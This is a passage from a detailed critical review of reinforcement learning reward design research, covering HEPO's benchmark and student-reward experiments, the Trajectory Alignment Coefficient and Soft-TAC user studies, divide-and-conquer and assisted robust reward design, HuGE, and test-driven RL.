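In the simplified cabinet task without discounting, the arm earns 0.9 once for moving from a state with a heuristic reward of 0 to the hovering position. It earns nothing more for staying there, which removes the reason to hover forever. But pulling the door takes the arm to states with a heuristic reward of 0.5, so it loses 0.4 by leaving the hovering position, before it has earned any task reward. A potential that rose steadily from reaching to gripping to pulling would have given much better guidance, but someone would have had to design it.

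Lee and colleagues' result shows that a designer can't expect good performance from putting an existing reward straight into the formula, which someone who has never written a potential might well try. It doesn't support their conclusion that the guarantee of policy invariance "rarely holds in practice", because a low score after limited training is compatible with the theorem.

HuRL had a similar handicap, because it was given the heuristic reward instead of the long-run estimate that Cheng and colleagues designed it to use. Its guidance also fades during training, so in a task with a binary reward, a policy that has not succeeded by the time the guidance is gone has nothing left to learn from. HEPO always keeps H in its objective, which may help on such tasks. A separate test on a sparse reaching task used Cheng and colleagues' code and a different training algorithm, soft actor-critic.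 HEPO and HuRL performed about equally well in that test, although HuRL's settings were tuned for the task and HEPO's were not.

The weighted sum is the most important baseline because most practitioners use it. Lee and colleagues chose λ = 1 because it worked best on three tasks (Ant, FrankaCabinet and AllegroHand, in which a robot hand turns an object), then used it on all 29. Tuning λ separately for each task would probably have raised the baseline's score, but trying five weights with five seeds on 29 tasks takes 725 training runs, compared with 145 for HEPO at its default setting. The comparison is therefore fair to someone who lacks the compute to tune λ, but it doesn't show that HEPO beats a well-tuned sum.

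### What produces the improvement

Lee and colleagues used the same three tasks to test parts of the method separately. Replacing the heuristic policy with a task-only reference, as in EIPO, gave better results than task-only training but much worse results than standard HEPO, and sometimes worse than heuristic-only training. When they kept the heuristic policy but let only one policy collect data at a time, performance dropped midway through training and never caught up. They suspect that a batch from one policy differs too much from what the other would do, which makes PPO's corrections unreliable.

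These tests show that the second policy matters, but not whether it matters as a standard to beat or as a source of data, because changing the policy changes both. A task-only policy sets a lower standard, and it also fills half of every batch with runs that may contain no successes.

HEPO also worked well over a wide range of λ on all three tasks, unlike the weighted sum. Scaling the heuristic reward by λ has much the same effect as starting α at a different value. For example, λ = 0.1 gives the same initial balance as α = 9. Changing the initial α directly also made little difference. This may be because α corrects a bad starting weight during training, or because the balance between the rewards matters less when half the data comes from a policy that already succeeds.

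The released code gives some reason to favour the second explanation. The official repository from MIT's Improbable AI lab, *Improbable-AI/hepo*, sets the learning rate for α to 0.0001 in its standard command, a hundredth of the value in the paper. If the code updates α once per iteration with Adam, as the paper describes, α could rise by only about 0.15 over the 1,500 iterations of the cabinet task. The main policy's objective would then barely differ from J + H with a weight of 1, the baseline that HEPO beat. Even over the 15,000 iterations of the longest tasks, α could rise by only about 1.5. At those settings, most of HEPO's advantage would have to come from sharing data between the policies.

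That inference depends on details of the code, and the published results may have used the paper's setting. A version of HEPO with two policies and α fixed at zero would test it, but Lee and colleagues' ablations don't include one. The answer matters to anyone relying on the constraint, because sharing data doesn't guarantee that the main policy will outperform the heuristic one.

HEPO also did well in one test outside robotics, on Montezuma's Revenge, where the heuristic reward was an exploration bonus. It outperformed EIPO and, with a fifth as many frames, roughly matched the score that PPO with the same bonus had reached after 2 billion. But this result and the robot results all come from the lab that developed both methods, and there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. Anyone attempting one would have to decide which learning rate to use for α.

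## The experiment in which students wrote the rewards

On the 29 benchmark tasks, HEPO trained on heuristic rewards that specialists had already refined. Lee and colleagues also tested it on rewards that twelve graduate students wrote in a short time. The students all wrote rewards for the FrankaCabinet task, which Lee and colleagues chose because the benchmark's own reward for it is heavily engineered and has many terms. HEPO performed much better than PPO with the students' rewards, but a third of the rewards failed with both algorithms.

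### How the students worked

Lee and colleagues supplied the task reward. Each student wrote a heuristic reward to help the algorithm earn as much task return as possible, then revised it repeatedly, using videos and learning curves to check each version.

One group of students used PPO while revising their rewards, and the other used HEPO, to guard against overfitting the rewards to one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained policies on each student's final reward with both algorithms. They also tried HuRL and potential-based shaping.

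Scores use the same scale as in the benchmark comparison, so PPO trained on the benchmark's heuristic reward scores 1. Plain PPO used only the student's heuristic reward, while the other three methods also used the task reward.

| Method | Interquartile mean (95% interval) | Probability of beating plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.52) | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 33% |
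| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.03) | 73% |

The probabilities seem to count a tie as half a win, since potential-based shaping almost never earned any task reward and could hardly have reached 22% otherwise. If so, ties account for about 12 of HEPO's 73 percentage points. On the nine rewards where HEPO had the higher average, a HEPO run beat a PPO run about 81% of the time.

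### The twelve rewards one by one

Lee and colleagues label the rewards H1 to H12 and plot the average score for each. Potential-based shaping scored 0.01 on H1 and 0.00 on the rest, so the table omits it.

| Reward | Plain PPO | HuRL | HEPO | Reported fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1.60 | 0.97 | 2.12 | |
| H3 | 1.49 | 0.53 | 2.13 | |
| H7 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 2.11 | |
| H8 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 2.16 | |
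| H11 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 2.09 | |
| H2 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.96 | Different weights |
| H5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.68 | Different weights |
| H6 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 2.01 | Different weights |
| H4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | |
| H10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
| H9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Reversed distance term |
| H12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Reversed distance term |

Five rewards did better than the benchmark's reward even with plain PPO, and HEPO raised their scores by about 0.5. Three did poorly with PPO and much better with HEPO. The other four were useless or nearly useless with every method.

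HEPO's confidence interval lay entirely above PPO's on nine of the twelve rewards. One of the nine is H4, where HEPO scored 0.07 and PPO scored 0.00. That difference may be statistically reliable, but an arm that scores 0.07 hardly opens the drawer, so eight is a fairer count of useful improvements.

HEPO's improvements over PPO add up to 6.1 points across the twelve rewards. The three rewards with different weights account for 54% of that, the five good rewards for 44%, and the four failures for 1%.

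The averages in the plot don't match the reported interquartile means well. The middle six of the twelve averages give a mean of 0.73 for PPO and 1.49 for HEPO, compared with the reported 0.44 and 0.94. An interquartile mean over individual runs can be lower than one over averages, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap. With five runs per reward, it would require HEPO's best 15 of 60 runs to average about 3.2, and its highest average on any reward was 2.16. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. HEPO scores about twice as high as PPO either way, but 0.94 is just below the benchmark's level and 1.49 is well above it.

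### Bad weights and backwards signs

H2, H5 and H6 resemble the benchmark's reward but weight its terms differently. In H5, for example, the penalty on large motor commands has a weight of 1, whereas Lee and colleagues give the original weight as 7.5. Other weights changed too, so the low PPO score can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

With all three of these rewards, plain PPO opened the drawer at least some of the time, which gave HEPO successful runs to learn from and a heuristic policy worth beating. The size of the improvement still varied a lot. H2 and H5 scored about the same with PPO (0.36 and 0.30), but HEPO reached 0.96 with H2 and 1.68 with H5. It would have been impossible to predict from the PPO scores alone which reward HEPO would improve more.

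The faults in H9 and H12, the two rewards with a backwards distance term, are easier to follow. The students' exact formulas may have differed from the benchmark's, but reversing the benchmark's distance term shows how strong the effect can be. The original term is

(1/(1 + d²))²

where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the drawer handle. The value doubles when the gripper is within 2 centimetres. If the sign is reversed and the weight is 1, the arm loses 0.25 per step at a distance of one metre, 0.64 at half a metre and about 2 at the handle. The extra reward for getting very close has become an extra penalty in the one place where the arm can do its job.

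HEPO scored 0.00 on both of these rewards. This failure would follow from its formulas if neither policy ever earned task reward, but Lee and colleagues don't report how the weight on the task reward changed in these runs.

Hu and colleagues' learned weights did recover from a reversed hint in cartpole, where task return varies between runs from the start. The same mistake can therefore be fairly harmless in one task and ruin training in another.

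Both students submitted a reversed term even though they could watch videos of the arm. They may have run out of time after one or two attempts, or seen the arm back away without working out which line of code caused it. Lee and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, which would help distinguish these explanations. They also don't describe what was wrong with H4 and H10, so the cause of half the failures is unknown.

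### What "expert-level" means

In their 2025 revision, Lee and colleagues conclude that with HEPO, even non-expert rewards can reach expert-level performance. If expert level means a score of 1, seven of the twelve rewards reached it with HEPO, and H2 scored 0.96. But five of those seven had also reached it with plain PPO, so HEPO raised only H5 and H6 from below expert level to above it.

The five best student rewards scored between 1.49 and 1.62 with plain PPO, at least 49% above the benchmark's reward. This seems at odds with Lee and colleagues' statement that non-experts' rewards are worse than experts'. The average over all twelve students was 0.77, below the benchmark's score of 1. However, treating the students as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.2 for that average, so the study doesn't establish that students' rewards are worse on average.

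A student could have beaten a carefully engineered reward in at least two ways. One is by having a narrower goal: the students were trying to maximise task return, while the benchmark's reward also discourages large motor commands and a particular bad style of opening the drawer. An arm that yanks the drawer open quickly can score above 1 even if the benchmark's designer would have disliked the motion.

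The students may also have started from the benchmark's reward. Lee and colleagues say that the students were "writing the reward function", but also that they were instructed to "edit the heuristic reward function". H2, H5 and H6 resemble the benchmark's reward, which suggests that at least some students had seen it. Editing a working reward is much easier than writing one from scratch, because the terms are already chosen. If the students did have the original, the study mostly measures how well people modify an expert's work.

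The comparison with a score of 1 also changes both the reward and the algorithm, because it sets a student's reward with HEPO against the benchmark's reward with PPO. A fair test of the designers would use the same algorithm for both rewards. Lee and colleagues' training curves include HEPO with the benchmark's reward. It finishes above the other methods shown, on a scale that runs to about 2, which suggests a score of roughly 2.

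| Reward | Plain PPO | HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's reward | 1 | roughly 2 |
| Average of all twelve students | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Average of the best five with PPO | 1.58 | 2.12 |

By this comparison, the average student was about 0.2 behind the benchmark with PPO and about 0.7 behind with HEPO. HEPO raised the expert's score as well as the students'. The best five students matched the benchmark with HEPO, so a student can write a reward as good as the expert's for this task. But they also beat the benchmark with PPO, so HEPO isn't the reason they matched it.

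### The missing comparison with J + H

HEPO receives the task reward, which is the simplest of its several differences from plain PPO. If a student's heuristic reward gives too little credit for an open drawer, plain PPO has no other source of information about success. HEPO gets an extra 1 for every step on which the drawer is open.

In an invented example, a badly weighted reward gives 1.5 per step for resting beside the handle and 1.2 for holding the drawer open. If PPO learns the best policy for that reward alone, it will rest beside the handle. Adding the task reward raises the reward for holding the drawer open to 2.2 per step, which makes opening it the better choice. The plain sum J + H is enough to produce this change, without a second policy or a constraint.

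Lee and colleagues tested that sum on the 29 benchmark tasks, but they don't report results for it in the student experiment, or for training on the task reward alone. Without those results, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.44 to 0.94 came from HEPO's method and how much from giving the algorithm the task reward.

On the benchmark tasks, J + H did slightly worse than the heuristic reward alone. The benchmark's cabinet reward already contains large bonuses for opening the drawer, so the task reward J adds little. With a finger on each side of the handle, the three bonuses total 2 per step once the drawer has passed its final threshold. A student who forgot such a bonus, or made it too small, would gain much more from adding J.

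Access to the task reward doesn't guarantee an improvement, since HuRL and potential-based shaping also had it and both did worse than plain PPO. But unlike J + H, these two methods also transform the heuristic reward or reduce its influence over time. Potential-based shaping scored almost zero even with the five best student rewards. A student who had written one of those rewards and trained with that method would probably have concluded that the reward was bad.

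This missing result matters to non-experts because adding a task reward to a heuristic one takes a single line of code, while HEPO requires a second policy and a modified training algorithm. If the simple sum had scored 0.9 on the students' rewards, most people would have little reason to use anything more complicated.

### How much the quality of the reward still mattered

In the abstract of the conference version, Lee and colleagues claim that HEPO outperforms the heuristic policy "regardless of the heuristic rewards' quality". Their lab, Improbable AI, repeats this wording in its code repository. Taken literally, the claim is false for H9, H10 and H12, where both algorithms scored 0. In the 2025 abstract, Lee and colleagues drop the phrase and claim only that HEPO can do well even with rewards that non-experts designed.

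An analysis in the appendix also contradicts the stronger wording. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between a reward's average score with plain PPO and its average score with HEPO, and they conclude that better heuristic rewards lead to better results with HEPO. The square of the correlation is about 0.8, so the PPO score statistically accounts for around 80% of the variation in the HEPO score.

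The four failed rewards raise the correlation because they score 0 with both algorithms. Among the other eight, it is still about 0.78.

How HEPO changed the differences between designers depends on whether the failures count:

| Standard deviation of the students' scores | Plain PPO | HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve rewards | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| The eight that worked at least partly with PPO | 0.60 | 0.41 |

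HEPO reduced the spread by about a third among students whose rewards got the drawer open at least sometimes. It increased the spread across the whole group, because results improved for the good rewards but stayed at zero for the worst. So with HEPO, fine-tuning the weights matters less, but getting the basic direction right matters at least as much as before.

A designer who can't tell which kind of mistake they made should therefore be careful about relying on HEPO. If the arm sometimes succeeds but the results are disappointing, switching to HEPO may well help. If the arm never succeeds, the twelve rewards give little reason to expect HEPO to fix the problem, and the time is probably better spent looking for an error in the code.

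### Twelve students and one cabinet

HEPO's average was higher than PPO's on nine rewards and lower on none. If the two algorithms were equally good, the chance of nine wins with no losses would be about 1 in 512. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Treating the students as a sample of possible designers gives an average gain of 0.51, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.8.

Lee and colleagues report much narrower intervals, such as 73% to 74% for the 73% probability of improvement. An interval that narrow can only reflect chance differences between training runs on these twelve rewards, not the possibility that twelve other students would have written quite different ones. Four of the twelve rewards failed, for example, but the true failure rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

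All twelve rewards were also for the same task, which involves a single arm, a short sequence of movements and a clear moment of success. In a longer task, a designer might be more likely to forget a stage, which is not among the faults that Lee and colleagues describe. In a walking task, the robot collects some task reward almost from the start, so a misleading heuristic reward may be easier to overcome.

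Another problem is that the students may not have been novices. Lee and colleagues described the study as a test of rewards designed "in the wild" in the 2024 conference version, then as a test of non-expert rewards in the 2025 revision, although the students and results were the same. Some of the students might have counted as experts by Booth and colleagues' criteria, and none of them can represent lay people who don't program.

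Lee and colleagues don't break the scores down by the students' proficiency either, so the published results don't show whether the more skilled students wrote the higher-scoring rewards. A beginner may have written H8 and a robotics specialist H9. The twelve scores vary widely, which shows that the choice of reward mattered a great deal, but they don't show that training or experience did.

Several basic details about the procedure are missing too:

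- how long the students had, beyond "a short time frame"
- how many times each student revised the reward
- what the written instructions were
- how many students were in each group
- which rewards came from which group

In the conference paper's checklist, Lee and colleagues mark the questions about participants' instructions and pay as not applicable, though they acknowledge that twelve people took part.

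The missing group labels matter because HEPO may have changed when students stopped revising. If a reward had bad weights, a student using PPO would see the arm perform poorly and keep working on the reward, while a student using HEPO might see it perform well and move on. Rewards from the HEPO group could then be worse for PPO because students had no reason to fix them. If H2, H5 and H6 all came from that group, the improvement on those rewards would partly reflect how students developed them.

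Finally, the students already had a sound task reward, which measures success, but someone designing rewards for a new application usually has to write that too. HEPO's success with the students' hints is therefore not evidence that it would work with a badly chosen task reward.

### An experiment that could separate skill from algorithm

A better study would recruit people with clearly different experience, such as practitioners who have designed rewards for real projects and programmers who have never trained an agent. They would all start with an empty file and the same instructions, time and number of training runs. Each would write rewards for several tasks, including one where agents often succeed early in training and one where they rarely do.

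Half of each group, chosen at random, would revise their rewards using J + H and the other half using HEPO. The researchers would then train policies on every final reward in four ways:

- the heuristic reward alone
- J + H
- HEPO with the extra weight on the task reward held at zero
- full HEPO

Comparing the heuristic reward alone with J + H would show the effect of adding the task reward. The version with the extra weight at zero would show what the second policy and the shared data contribute. Any further improvement from full HEPO would come from enforcing the constraint. Training on the task reward alone would complete the comparison and need only a few runs per task, because it doesn't use anyone's heuristic reward.

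The most informative result would be the change in the gap between the two groups. Suppose the practitioners average 1.0 with J + H and the programmers 0.5. If HEPO raises these averages to 1.3 and 1.2, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so experience matters much less. If it raises them to 1.5 and 1.0, both groups do better, but the gap is still 0.5.

Twelve people wouldn't be enough to tell these results apart. The students' PPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.74, so with one task per person, it would take about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 between two groups. Detecting a reduction of 0.3 in the gap would take about 40 per group, judging by how much HEPO's improvement varied between the students' rewards.

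The final comparison would require 4,800 training runs, five for each combination of 80 people, three tasks and four ways of training. Lee and colleagues note that each of their runs fits on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, so recruiting 40 practitioners might well be harder than finding the computing power.

A much smaller experiment could answer part of the question without new participants. Training J + H on the twelve existing student rewards would take 60 runs, five per reward. If the researchers also released the group labels, anyone could check whether the rewards that did badly with PPO came mainly from students who had developed them with HEPO.

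## User studies of aids for people who specify rewards

The twelve students could check a cabinet reward only by training an arm on it, which takes computing time. Some aids check a reward before any training, and others let people provide something easier to specify than a reward, such as a comparison between two pictures. User studies of these aids have involved reinforcement learning researchers, paid online workers and unpaid volunteers. Most of these participants had a smaller task than the students, who wrote their own reward code.

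### Scoring a reward against an expert's ranking

In many projects, the person who writes the reward isn't the one who knows what good behaviour looks like. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this situation. The second person, the domain expert, ranks some example runs from best to worst. A program then works out each run's return under the proposed reward and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

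coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The measure is Kendall's τ, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards, with an adjustment for ties. It again runs from −1 to 1.

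Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Option | Expected return | Rank under the reward | Rank a person would likely give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky driver | 4 | 2 | 3 |
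| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six possible pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the pair that disagrees, the reward makes driving worthwhile despite an unacceptable crash rate, a fault that Knox and colleagues found in all nine driving rewards they could test. Raising the crash penalty to 100 would lower the risky driver's return to −1 and raise the coefficient to 1. But a driver who crashes on 5% of trips would then earn 4.5, still more than a parked car, so a perfect coefficient shows agreement only on the options that the expert ranked.

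The coefficient also doesn't measure how fast an agent will learn. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a potential to the reward doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the runs start from the same distribution of states. In the five-cell corridor, the good potential and the reversed one would therefore get the same coefficient, although an agent learns far more slowly with the reversed one.

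Eleven practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning tried the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty, the grid game that Booth and colleagues used. In each round they saw two rewards and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. The expert was a program that ranked runs by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better, on average across three algorithms and a range of settings, than agents trained on the other. Each participant worked under all three conditions.

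| Information shown | Share of better rewards chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficients | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficients and a chart of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, while three chose correctly every time. So the ability to judge a reward by reading it varied a lot, even among researchers. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

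A participant could have done well just by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient. The study is therefore better evidence that the coefficient identifies good rewards than that it helps people understand them. The conditions were also favourable, because the ranking came from the same measure later used to judge which reward was better. A human expert may rank inconsistently or overlook something. The method also requires varied runs to rank, which Muslimani and colleagues got from agents partly trained on several rewards.

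### Tuning eight weights

Participants in that study only chose between finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners, each with a master's degree or a PhD, the harder task of tuning the weights of eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. They first watched 15 pairs of video clips, each marked to show which clip a domain expert, who was one of the researchers, preferred.

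After every change of weights, all eleven participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The other five could have worked out something similar by counting the pairs their reward ranked correctly, so the aid only summarized information that everyone had. Neither group trained an agent while tuning.

The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. They landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The results for individual participants, in order of their final coefficient, show what the averages hide:

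| Final coefficient | Participant saw it | Landings on the pad | Notable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% | Rewards crashing |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | Rewards moving away from the pad |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | Rewards moving away from the pad |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | Rewards only a safe landing |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | |
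| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | |

Three practitioners gave an important term the wrong sign, as two of the students had with the cabinet. These practitioners' rewards had the three lowest coefficients, so the coefficient is good for detecting this kind of error, though one of the three could see the low score and submitted the reward anyway. Coefficients between 0.61 and 0.75 predicted little about how well agents would learn. The reward function with a coefficient of 0.73 gave points only for a safe landing. It ranked the clips well, but agents trained on it seldom learned to land on the pad because they got no points for progress towards landing.

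The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test and would be roughly twice that in a two-sided test. The group that saw the coefficient also rated its own experience slightly higher (5.8 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1), but they still changed their weights 44 times on average, against 50 in the other group.

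### Letting an optimiser do the tuning

Since tuning remained laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights from the expert's preferences. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it changes only when a pair switches order, so small changes to the weights usually have no effect on it. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is smooth. For clips with returns G₁ and G₂ under the current reward, it averages

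y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs, where y is 1 if the expert preferred the first clip and −1 if the expert preferred the second. The constant α sets how sharply the score responds to differences in return.

The tanh curve is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. At α = 1, a pair that the reward misranks by 3 points affects the weights only about one-eightieth as much as one misranked by half a point. Badly misranked pairs keep a strong influence under cross-entropy, the usual method. Soft-TAC therefore limits the harm from a mistaken answer, but it may also ignore a correct answer that the current reward strongly contradicts. Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers don't change the best solution, but the proof assumes an infinitely large α, and their experiments used α = 1. The proof also assumes that every pair is more likely to get a right answer than a wrong one, and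 that some available reward fits all the right answers.

On Lunar Lander, with 148 pairs that one person had judged, agents trained on Soft-TAC's rewards landed on the pad in 70% of runs, against 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Soft-TAC's result was similar to that of the practitioners who had seen the coefficient and significantly better than that of those who hadn't. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad in every run. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, rewards learned from six people's ratings led to an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for the true reward.

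Soft-TAC did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its average best lap took 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for the default reward and 277.7 for cross-entropy. But the preferences there came automatically from lap times, and the program learned only the weight on progress along the track. The other weights kept the values that specialists had chosen. Learning from preferences removes the tuning, but someone still has to decide which quantities go into a weighted-sum reward.

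### One reward for each environment

A reward often has to work in several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one may spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them using inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. This approach treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than the final definition. For example, if the designer of a self-driving car had only dry roads in mind, the written reward gives good evidence about what they want on dry roads and hardly any about wet ones.

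The approach assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment in front of them:

P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

A higher β means the designer makes fewer mistakes. Multiplying a starting guess by these probabilities for all the environments gives the probability of each possible true reward. The robot then plans with the average of the likely rewards.

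The separate rewards needn't agree. For example, a robot can cross a patch of mud or walk around it. In the first yard, walking around takes 3 extra steps, and the designer writes a mud penalty of 10, so the robot walks around. In the second yard, it takes 6 extra steps, and the designer writes a penalty of 1, so the robot crosses. Although the written penalties differ, both routes are consistent with a true penalty between 3 and 6. If β is 1 and half the possible written rewards lead to each route, a true penalty of 4.5 is between five and six times as likely as a penalty of 1 or 8.

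The researchers tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people set rewards for a grid with different kinds of terrain, and another 60 set them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each person set the reward weights with sliders, once for all environments together and once for each environment separately.

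Averaged over the two studies, the separate method took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost in new environments compared with the best plan. Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the job, so the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the rewards that people had written for all environments together. The separate method still had significantly lower regret.

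Further grid experiments showed when splitting helps. With five kinds of terrain, it worked best when each environment contained three or four of them. The two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all five, because the designer had to balance everything each time, and when each contained only two, because the balance was easy to find anyway. Splitting clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower with splitting in all four cases.

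Apart from HuGE's volunteers, these participants had the least technical job in this section. They saw the desired path on the screen and moved sliders until the robot followed it. The planner found the best path for any slider setting, so participants never had to consider whether a learning agent would find it. The results are good evidence that lay people can scale reward terms when someone else has prepared everything else.

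### Choosing environments that expose a bad reward

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, a program chooses the environments that a designer would otherwise have to choose, one by one. It uses inverse reward design to track which true rewards are still plausible, then proposes the environment in which the designer's next reward should remove the most uncertainty. The designer checks how the robot behaves there and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

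In the mud example, the first two yards narrow the penalty to between 3 and 6. A third yard would be almost useless if its detour were 1 step, because the robot should walk around the mud at any penalty in that range, or 10 steps, because it should always cross. The most useful detour is about 4.5 steps, since the robot should cross if the penalty is lower than that and walk around if it is higher. Such environments also tend to expose faults in the current reward, although the method doesn't search for failures directly.

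The researchers used a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the left lane and the reward has six weighted terms. They compared the method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than either alternative. Crowded roads weren't always the most revealing, and in one case the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

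They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice, each expert revised rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. The researchers had no true reward for these experts, so they counted violations of seven rules, including those against colliding and leaving the road. Rewards revised with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the behaviour that the experts rated worst, including near misses with other cars, broke none of the rules, so a program that only counted violations would have overlooked it.

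The designer still has to notice poor driving and know how to change the weights. All 14 participants were experts, so the study can't show whether a novice could use a revealing failure. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it plans a route for every combination of a plausible reward and a candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that would be 100,000 plans in each round, and for the cabinet arm each plan would be a full training run.

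### Comparisons that steer exploration

Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, asks people for neither code nor weights. It shows them two pictures and asks which is closer to the goal. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, designed it for people who answer rarely and sometimes wrongly. HuGE repeats four steps:

1. It uses people's answers to estimate how far each visited state is from the goal.
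2. It picks a visited state, favouring those that seem close to the goal, and runs the current policy to get there.
3. From that state it takes random actions and records where they lead.
4. It trains the policy on all the recorded runs, treating states that a run reached as if they had been its goals.

The last step limits the harm from wrong answers. If an arm tries to reach a drawer handle and ends up at a lamp, the run is still a correct example of how to reach the lamp. HuGE trains the policy on such examples, which are correct regardless of anyone's opinion. Wrong answers can misdirect the arm's exploration but can't change its objective.

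The more common approach turns people's comparisons into a reward and trains the policy to maximise it. If people mistakenly rate hovering beside a drawer's handle as better than pulling it, the robot arm learns to hover. Under HuGE, the arm may spend a lot of time exploring from the hovering position, but once it opens the drawer, it can learn from that run.

How much time a wrong answer wastes depends on how heavily HuGE weights its distance estimates. It picks a state to explore from with probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance). Suppose three states have true distances of 1, 2 and 5, but wrong answers have swapped the first and last estimates. HuGE then explores from the closest state only 1.3% of the time at α = 1, and 20% of the time at α = 0.2. But the lower α also makes less use of correct answers. Torne and colleagues found that adding noise to the answers slowed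 learning without preventing it, though a long enough delay would still make a run with a fixed budget fail.

The most relevant comparison for reward design comes from the HuGE simulations, which used a simple, untuned reward for each of six tasks. PPO did very poorly on most tasks when it trained directly on that reward. HuGE learned the tasks using the same reward only to generate answers to comparisons. A reward can therefore be good enough for deciding where to explore even if it is too crude to maximise.

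In a test of HuGE, 109 unpaid volunteers from 13 countries judged pictures of a simulated kitchen in which a robot had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet. They were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree. Most spent about two minutes judging, and together they gave 2,678 answers. HuGE learned better from these answers than from ones generated by the simple reward. It also learned better from them than from 1,670 answers given by four people, but the larger group gave 60% more answers, so this doesn't show that having a more varied group helped.

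Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move objects and to draw the letter U. These experiments began with five demonstrations and used 130 and 150 answers, with each set coming from one person.

The volunteers needed only to recognise progress, and they could skip a pair if they were unsure. The researchers supplied everything else, including a goal state. Requiring a goal state restricts the tasks HuGE can handle, because a picture of an open drawer can't show whether the arm opened it gently.

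### Tests that a run must pass

Requirements such as gentleness are easier to express as tests on a whole run. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) replaces the hand-written reward with two kinds of test. A pass-fail test defines part of what counts as success, and an indicative test gives a number that helps the agent learn. Knox and colleagues recommend the same separation between task reward and heuristic reward, but this method requires it from the start.

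For the cabinet, the pass-fail tests might check that the drawer ends up open, that motor effort stays below a limit and that no finger goes too far past the handle. The indicative tests might measure the drawer's position, the total effort and the gripper's average distance from the handle. The program compares pairs of runs using a fixed order of rules. A run is better if it passes more pass-fail tests or harder ones. The program considers the indicative tests only after that, and it treats all runs that pass every test as equally good.

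Suppose the arm hovers gently in one run and jerks the drawer open with too much effort in another. Each run passes two of the three tests, but opening the drawer is the harder test, so the second run ranks higher. Hovering for longer doesn't improve the first run's position, because the rules compare whole runs instead of adding up a bonus at each step. Comparing whole runs addresses the mistake that most of Booth and colleagues' participants made when they judged one situation at a time.

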